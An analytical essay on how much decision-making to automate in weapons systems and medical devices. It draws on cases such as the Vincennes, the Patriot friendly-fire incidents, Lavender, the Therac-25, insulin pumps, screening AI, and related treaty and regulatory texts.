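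Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers an explanation that puts more of the blame on the system. Aegis had first given the airliner one track number, then changed it to match another ship's number for the same aircraft. The old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

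A lower level of automation couldn't have helped much, because people already made the decision to fire, but more automation in analysing the information might have. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis, and a display that marked the aircraft as climbing in an air corridor would have contradicted the operator's reports.

This doesn't mean that Aegis should have made the decision. It can fire automatically under rules that the crew enters beforehand, and with a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft within a certain distance, it might have shot down the airliner too. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The Sides didn't have Aegis, but it wasn't in a gun battle, so its captain had more attention to spare.

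### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery sent the coded query that friendly aircraft should answer, but it got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other air traffic.

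The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

In the Tornado shootdown, the board described a Patriot crew that had about a minute to act and launched the missile themselves. This was closer to control by consent than to the ten-second veto that Cummings describes. The crew's approval failed as a safeguard because they had no evidence against the system's label for the aircraft.

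In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and commanders ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Keeping the launchers on standby had been the last human safeguard, and the commanders didn't realise that by removing it they were deciding to fire.

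In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But its operation was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack rather than a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

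The kind of war matters because the share of alarms that are false depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties. Almost a third of its alarms would then be false if the enemy fired nine missiles, but fewer than one in 200 if the enemy fired 900.

### Choosing a level for missile defence

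A lower level of automation would probably have helped in the F/A-18 case, because someone would have had to approve a launch at that particular target. It would have done little for the Tornado unless the Patriot crew also had better information or a reason to wait. The two Patriot cases therefore support changes at different stages, and so does the Vincennes case, in which the crew rejected correct data instead of accepting a wrong label.

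Consent is the better setting when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. A crew can approve nine launches over several weeks, and an unnecessary launch is a large part of the risk. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute, the crew has two seconds for each, and approval becomes a formality that may lead to deaths. Control by veto is then easier to justify, provided commanders have cleared friendly and civilian aircraft from the area. The veto setting should lapse when the attack ends, because otherwise a crew may forget it is on.

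A designer can also help the crew use the available time better without changing the level of automation. Suppose an incoming object will arrive in 60 seconds and the battery must launch within 40 to intercept it. A display that shows only "hostile" encourages the crew to fire at once. If it also shows the last safe moment to launch, the crew has a reason to use the 40 seconds, and in that time an aircraft may turn or answer a query. However, waiting may leave no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

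### Recommending people and buildings for attack in Gaza

Software for choosing targets on land usually isn't subject to this time limit, but it can create time pressure by producing more targets than people can examine. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. Press reports linked that output to the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

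The best-known account of Lavender, the system that listed people, comes from a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew about 10% of the names were wrong. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

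The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required an individual assessment of expected civilian harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who studied automation bias in cadets, also doubt the reports of very short reviews.

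In effect, the two sides disagree about which stage the software automated. On the military's account, it automated the analysis of information, and people selected the targets using other evidence as well. On the officers' account, people nominally approved each target but mostly accepted the software's selection. Both are possible with the same screen, so it would help to have records of which evidence analysts opened, how long they looked at it and how many names they refused. Refusals would be weak evidence of human judgment, though, unless most of the refused names had been wrongly selected.

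The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) uses the officers' figures to argue that a flexible standard of human judgement can become a formality in a long war with many targets. It presents the figures as more certain than they are and leaves out the Israeli denial. The argument still works as a warning, because a rule that requires approval without specifying what the reviewer must check would permit a 20-second review.

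### The 2026 strikes on Iran and the new American doctrine

In the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. The announcement doesn't establish that AI had any part in choosing the target. To judge the level of automation, the investigators would need to find out who or what proposed the target, how recent the information about the building was, and whether anyone could have noticed the school in the time available.

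Bloomberg also described a revision of the doctrine American forces follow when choosing targets, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. A new chapter describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale, this would be a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

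The Pentagon disputes that its AI makes these decisions now. An official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The statement is compatible with the doctrine, which is about the future. But like the Israeli statement, it describes only the formal arrangement, not how much reviewers check or how many recommendations they receive.

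When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, speed is a weak reason to move from consent to veto. The task needs no level higher than consent, which is adequate only if the software sends reviewers no more proposals than they can properly check.

Reviewers need information as much as they need time. For a building, they need to see when someone last confirmed its use, since a barracks can become a school or a shelter. For a person, they need the evidence behind the identification and any evidence against it, from sources the software didn't use. Approvals should expire, as they should for a weapon that searches an area. Some targets on land move or threaten troops, which leaves less time for review. That may justify reviewing those targets faster, but not the whole list.

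### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't fix a level of automation. Under its definitions, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

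Some of its requirements apply directly to the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or request further input.

In the F/A-18 case, an operator who understood the procedure for readying the launchers could still have missed its effect in automatic mode. Tests of these requirements should therefore ask operators to predict what the weapon will do after each command in every mode, as well as check whether they can find the right button.

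Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships by engaging objects, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number. Both of the main tasks discussed here can therefore be exempt from the most demanding procedure, since one uses a missile battery in automatic mode and the other has a person send a missile to a target recommended by AI. Legal review and testing still apply to both.

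The Lieber Institute says the policy requires commanders and operators to be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. This is stronger than the directive's wording, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch if they conclude that people exercised appropriate judgement beforehand.

The directive may change soon, if it hasn't already. In early June 2026, a presidential national security memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

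A policy revision could affect suppliers as well as commanders. The Pentagon rejected the extra contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons sought by the AI company Anthropic, and insisted on access for any lawful use. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. A contractual limit that depends on a policy may weaken if the policy does, unless the contract specifies which version applies.

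### The draft treaty text and what states cut from it

States are discussing international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

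The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under its measures for achieving this, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning during use, without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a way of disabling itself.

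Under two further clauses that concern the operator more directly, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and prevent or reduce automation bias as much as possible. Both are recommendations, and neither includes a test of compliance. An army could claim to meet the first because its operators said in a survey that the screen was clear, even though the same operators might accept most of the system's errors.

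Delegates adopted the final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The table compares the draft with what participants and observers reported about the adopted text.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
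| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that use must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International humanitarian law only |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Cut |
| Design and development | Rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development cut |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Cut |
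| Permitted targets | Military objects within a defined perimeter | Limit to objects that are military by nature cut |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added during 2026, then cut |

Human Rights Watch reported most of these cuts and said that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had weakened the text. The chair himself removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. The limit on targets was gone by July, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

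For designers, the loss of explainability and traceability probably matters most. A commander can't judge whether a weapon will stay within its limits without knowing how predictably it behaves, and investigators can't reconstruct an attack without records. Removing the references to design could also encourage states to treat human control as a matter of training and orders, even though an operator can't make up for a display that leaves out the altitude.

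The change in word order may matter too. "Human judgement and control" suggests that a person provides both, while "control and human judgement" could be read as allowing software to provide some of the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both words.

The clauses on interfaces and automation bias seem to have survived in some form, though this is less certain. According to the United Nations, Peru's delegate on 3 September praised provisions on automation bias in that day's draft, and Human Rights Watch didn't list either clause among the cuts. Anyone who wants to rely on the clauses in a contract would need to check the wording of the final report.

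In a United Nations transcript, the chair also said that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the system can do, not what its designers meant it to do. On that reading, a missile battery with an automatic mode would seem to count even if its crew always uses the semi-automatic one. A weapon falls within the definition if people choose only a category of target, such as "tanks", and the weapon finds its own, but it may fall outside if they choose the particular enemy formation it attacks.

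The text doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because such software doesn't engage them. It would not apply to a system like Lavender, however little time reviewers spent on each name. The general law of war still applies to every attack that follows, but the text would give designers of targeting software no specific requirements.

### The November decision to elaborate an instrument

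At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so it may or may not become a binding protocol.

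By September, 70 of the 128 member states supported starting negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the states had to reach consensus, a large majority wasn't enough.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, but it has no section on interfaces. Until at least 2028, the detailed requirements will therefore have to come from national policies and the armies that buy the weapons.

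### What the different positions would mean for an interface

Suppose an army wants a weapon that circles over an area for up to an hour and attacks vehicles that match a profile. The positions in Geneva would lead to different controls for it.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. If the weapon attacks an hour after the bus returns to civilian service, the bus still matches the target profile but is no longer a lawful target. Under the restriction, the operator's menu would contain tanks and radars but no buses or people, and nobody in the field could add them. An inspector could check this without judging anybody's state of mind, but it wouldn't protect a civilian standing next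 to a tank, so the commander would also need to see who was in the area.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would likewise prohibit weapons that target people and any that people can't meaningfully control. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the coalition welcomed the paragraph containing the clause on understandable interfaces but insisted that real accountability depends on meaningful human control. It also wants people to understand what a system will do in the place where they use it. For the circling weapon, the commander would need a forecast of which objects in the permitted area might match the profile, including civilian ones, and a way to stop the attack, in addition to a map of the area. Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep the rule that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission.

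The United States opposes any fixed threshold for human control. In March its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to the Lieber Institute, a defensive counter-drone system may need less human input during an attack than a circling weapon in a city. This fits the evidence from Patriot, where the right setting depended on the number of missiles and friendly aircraft. Without a fixed threshold, however, each designer has to show that the chosen level is appropriate. For the circling weapon, this would require tests in the kind of area where the army plans to use it and a separate justification for each function. Good faith is also an odd standard for an interface, since the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries seem to have acted in good faith when they shot down aircraft by mistake.

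Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. On that reading, the most important screen would be the one where the commander sets the area, duration and targets. It should show what the settings permit in practice, for example that the weapon may attack up to four vehicles anywhere in 12 square kilometres for 60 minutes. Relying on this first authorisation is reasonable for a short mission over an empty area. Over a town, the commander's knowledge could be out of date within minutes, and an interface built only around the first authorisation would not prompt anyone to check again.

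Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and argued, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. This position doesn't imply any particular interface. One army could require a live view and an abort button for a circling weapon, while another could count launching it as sufficient control. A state that defends autonomous weapons on the grounds that they reduce harm would need to record what the weapon detected, what the operator could see and whom the attack killed, so that it could tell whether its chosen level of automation had saved lives.

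## Setting the level in medical devices and clinical decisions

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and some of them died. An operator had to start every treatment, so the machine was never above level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. Some medical devices now work at much higher levels with good results, so a low level of automation can't be what makes a device safe.

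### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than in electron treatment, which a metal target and a filter turned into X-rays a patient could survive. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the beam came on at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, the patient received a huge dose.

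Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The best-documented one took place in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return quickly through the other fields. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. But the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time.

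The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The manual didn't explain the code. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

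The first shot felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second one hit him. The operator was in another room, where the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He died five months later. Engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault, and the centre put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

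The operator had good reasons to continue. The machine stopped often, and until then the only result had been delay. A therapist at another clinic, who reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, had the impression from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible. The software also classed the fault as a "pause", which the operator could clear with one key, rather than a "suspend", which needed a full reset. The previous summer, in Hamilton, Ontario, another operator had pressed "P" four times because the screen showed "no dose" after each attempt. That patient probably received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

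The operators had control by consent, but their evidence came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. A working video monitor would have helped the operator in Tyler, but more time at the console would not have, because the console showed only a meaningless code and a dose reading that was far too low.

AECL's older Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the machine's fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL left many such protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion.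 It did not justify the figure and apparently did not count programming errors.

The Therac-20 had an additional automatic safeguard that didn't depend on the software, but it gave its operators no more authority than the Therac-25 did. The ten-level scale doesn't record this kind of safeguard.

AECL also didn't learn from the accidents or let its customers learn from them. It told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, though it had already investigated the one in Hamilton. Canadian regulators wanted dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, eventually found the cause by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the fault.

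### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin pumps operate at about level 8 for background insulin and level 5 for meals. The evidence for them is strong. In a 2019 trial, Sue Brown and colleagues gave 112 people with type 1 diabetes an automated pump and 56 others a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with glucose too low also fell slightly. Nobody in either group had an episode of severely low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed.

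Another design, the "bionic pancreas," automates more of the meal decision. Users enter their weight once and, instead of counting carbohydrates, describe each meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller. In a 2022 trial with 326 people, average blood sugar improved more with the device than with standard care. Episodes of severe low blood sugar occurred at yearly rates of 17.7 per 100 people with the device and 10.8 with standard care. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. For someone who often miscounts carbohydrates, the higher level of automation may still be safer.

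The wearer can intervene at any time by suspending delivery, eating sugar or injecting insulin. Parents can often follow a child's readings on a phone. Alarms sound for predicted low glucose, blocked tubing and a lost sensor signal. If the signal is lost for long, the pump typically returns to a preset rate. Most importantly, a wearer who doubts the sensor can prick a finger and measure glucose with a separate meter, a kind of check the operator in Tyler did not have.

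That check only helps if the wearer has a reason to make it. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its sensors could give falsely low readings, and reported seven deaths that might be connected. A pump that acts on a falsely low reading withholds insulin from someone who needs it, and its alarm prompts the wearer to eat sugar, which raises their blood sugar further.

Approval at level 5 can also fail. In 2023 Insulet recalled a phone app for its pump because the app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character, so .5 units became 5. Wearers had to confirm the dose, but people who think they know what they typed may not reread the number.

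### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots in hospitals are at level 1 of the medical robot scale, so they do much less by themselves than an insulin pump. Most of the evidence for these robots is about whether surgeons operate better with them, not about automation. In the ROLARR trial, published in 2017, surgeons operated on 471 people with rectal cancer, with or without a robot. They had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

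A few robots carry out a plan automatically. The AquaBeam removes excess prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon marks the area on an ultrasound image, and the robot moves the jet while the surgeon watches and holds down a foot pedal. This suits a cut that nobody can undo, because the water stops as soon as the surgeon releases the pedal. In a 2018 trial with 181 men, cutting took an average of 4 minutes with the robot and 27 minutes with the usual method, and symptoms improved about as much with either.

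In 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University went much further with experiments on gallbladders. They trained a system called SRT-H on demonstrations of surgery on pig organs. One part of its software processes the video and produces short instructions in plain language, such as "grab the gallbladder." Another part turns each instruction into movements. A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking. The robot had to find, clip and cut the duct and artery connected to the gallbladder, which took 17 tasks. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help and recovered from some of its mistakes, though it worked more slowly than a surgeon.

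The demonstration was impressive, but eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in perhaps 4 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. Researchers would need about 750 operations without such an injury to show the robot's rate was no higher. The organs also came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

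In these experiments, the robot chose and carried out its own movements. In a hospital, a surgeon could stop it, but stopping it wouldn't be enough if it had just cut an artery. Someone able to finish the operation would have to be ready at the table, which would remove much of the saving in surgeons' time.

### Reading images and screening

Clinics in the United States have used autonomous tests for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness, since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR. The system photographs the eye in an ordinary clinic and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No doctor reads the photographs before the patient gets the result. In the trial that supported the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people in primary care. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly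 cleared 91% of the others.

A specialist examines patients who test positive and can correct the machine's errors. Patients who test negative usually aren't tested again for a year, so nobody reviews the 13% of cases that the test misses.

The best argument for the test is that many patients would otherwise not be examined. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, young people with diabetes either had the autonomous test during a clinic visit or received a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 in the first group completed the test, but only 18 of the 83 in the second group (22%) completed an examination. Of the 25 who tested positive, 16 then saw a specialist.

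Suppose the same proportions held for 1,000 adults, of whom 100 have the disease. Referral alone would get about 22 of the 100 to a specialist. The autonomous test would flag 87 of the 100, and about 56 of those would follow up. It would also flag about 81 healthy people. A specialist may well read each photograph better than the machine, but that matters less than how many patients are never examined.

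Breast screening is different because radiologists already provide the service, and in many European countries two of them read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, used an AI score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

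This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The final results, published in 2026, also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which earlier screening might have found. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that AI was not substantially worse. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may never have caused harm, which is a problem with any more sensitive screening.

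A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, but the software's score determined how much human attention each woman received. This is automation at the second stage, with serious effects on the later ones. If the software scored a cancer too low, one radiologist could still catch it, though the low score might also influence that radiologist.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to leaving radiologists out. In 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues compared ways of reading the screening mammograms of 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI as the only initial reader found 246. But people discussed every flagged case before recalling a woman, so AI alone could clear a woman but couldn't send her for further tests.

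### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the trial covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the system checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to give the drug, then passes uncertain cases to a clinician. The trial excludes high-risk drugs.

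The plan is to raise the level in steps. Physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, which is control by consent. After that, the system would issue renewals on its own, at level 7 or above, except when its rules referred a case to a person. The trial was still in its first phase when the first results came out in May. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

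In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. If the system acted alone, all 65 would go through. Some would be harmless, because the physician may only have wanted a recent test result first or may have been wrong to disagree. To judge the risk, the state needs to know what would have happened to those 65 patients, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

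Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review. If they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, the 91% may also be too high, because doctors tend to defer to advice they have already seen. Even if there were no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%.

An earlier company study provides even weaker support because it tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic's AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%. When a prescription is renewed, the diagnosis is already known, and the main danger is a change since the last appointment, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

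Detecting such a change depends on what information the system has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compared the AI's information with what clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is reasonable, because a busy doctor may approve a renewal without opening the record. But a worried doctor can usually open it, while software without access can only ask the patient.

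### Why medicine accepts automation for insulin and not for withdrawing treatment

Hospitals use scores such as APACHE to inform decisions about life support, but doctors have resisted letting software make those decisions, even though software already adjusts insulin doses. Reversibility, feedback, consent and the harm of doing nothing explain most of the difference. The severity of the worst error doesn't explain it, because a wrong insulin dose can also kill.

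| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | How soon does an error show? | Does the patient agree to the automation? | What if nobody acts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background insulin | Mostly, by giving less next time or eating sugar | Minutes to hours | Yes, by choosing the pump | Serious illness within hours or days |
| Automatic cutting in surgery | Rarely | Seconds, if the surgeon can see it | Yes, before the operation | The disease continues, but a surgeon can operate |
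| Negative retinopathy test | Yes, by testing again | Months or years | Yes, if staff explain it | Many patients have no test |
| Prescription renewal | Usually, by stopping the drug | Days to months, and sometimes only in a blood test | Yes, by requesting it | The patient may run out of the drug |
| Withdrawing life support | No | Never, if the patient dies | Often unable to | The patient stays alive and doctors can decide later |

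Each insulin decision is easier to correct because it is small. Suppose a pump delivers 24 units of background insulin a day in 288 decisions, or about 0.08 units each. If one unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, accidentally doubling one dose lowers it by about 4 mg/dL more. This hardly matters when the target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the pump can give less five minutes later. But if a faulty sensor reads too high and the pump doubles 36 doses in a row, the extra 3 units lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, which could kill the wearer. The pump can reliably correct small errors only while its sensor readings are accurate, so it needs limits on the total dose as well as on each dose.

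A pump's records show its errors every day, but withdrawing life support gives no such feedback because the patient's death makes even a wrong prognosis look correct.

Doing nothing also has opposite effects in the two cases. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin constantly, even while asleep, and no nurse or parent could adjust it every five minutes. For a patient on life support, waiting until tomorrow keeps both options open. Waiting can cause harm if the patient is suffering or another patient needs the bed, but the decision is rarely needed within minutes, so a machine's speed helps little.

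The same factors suggest that Utah should improve feedback before raising the level of automation. Renewals are mostly reversible and patients ask for them, but a drug can damage the kidneys for months without the patient noticing. For drugs that need monitoring, the system could require a recent test result before renewing. That would make the automation safer without having a doctor approve every renewal.

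Sedation shows that these factors don't explain everything. It has fast feedback, and patients can consent to it. In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a machine that helped sedate healthy adults during colonoscopies and automatically reduced the dose when a patient's oxygen fell. In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated with the machine spent less time with low oxygen levels than those given the usual drugs. Anaesthesiologists opposed it, partly for safety reasons and partly, critics said, because it threatened their income. The machine sold badly, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016.

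### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act has a specific rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that rely on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
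- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The Therac-25 would have failed at least the Act's requirement about interpreting output, since nobody at the hospital could find out what "Malfunction 54" meant. But the Act wouldn't have applied, because the machine's software wasn't AI. An insulin pump that follows fixed rules written by engineers may fall outside the Act for the same reason.

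The rule requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a device at level 7 or 8 could comply if someone can monitor and stop it. The rule also doesn't specify how much time the overseer needs. Stopping in a "safe state" will be the hardest requirement for many devices. An insulin pump that stops delivering isn't safe for long, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut is safe only if a surgeon can continue.

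Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but no such requirement applies to a diagnosis or a dose.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then leave the interface unchanged, even if hospitals find problems with it.

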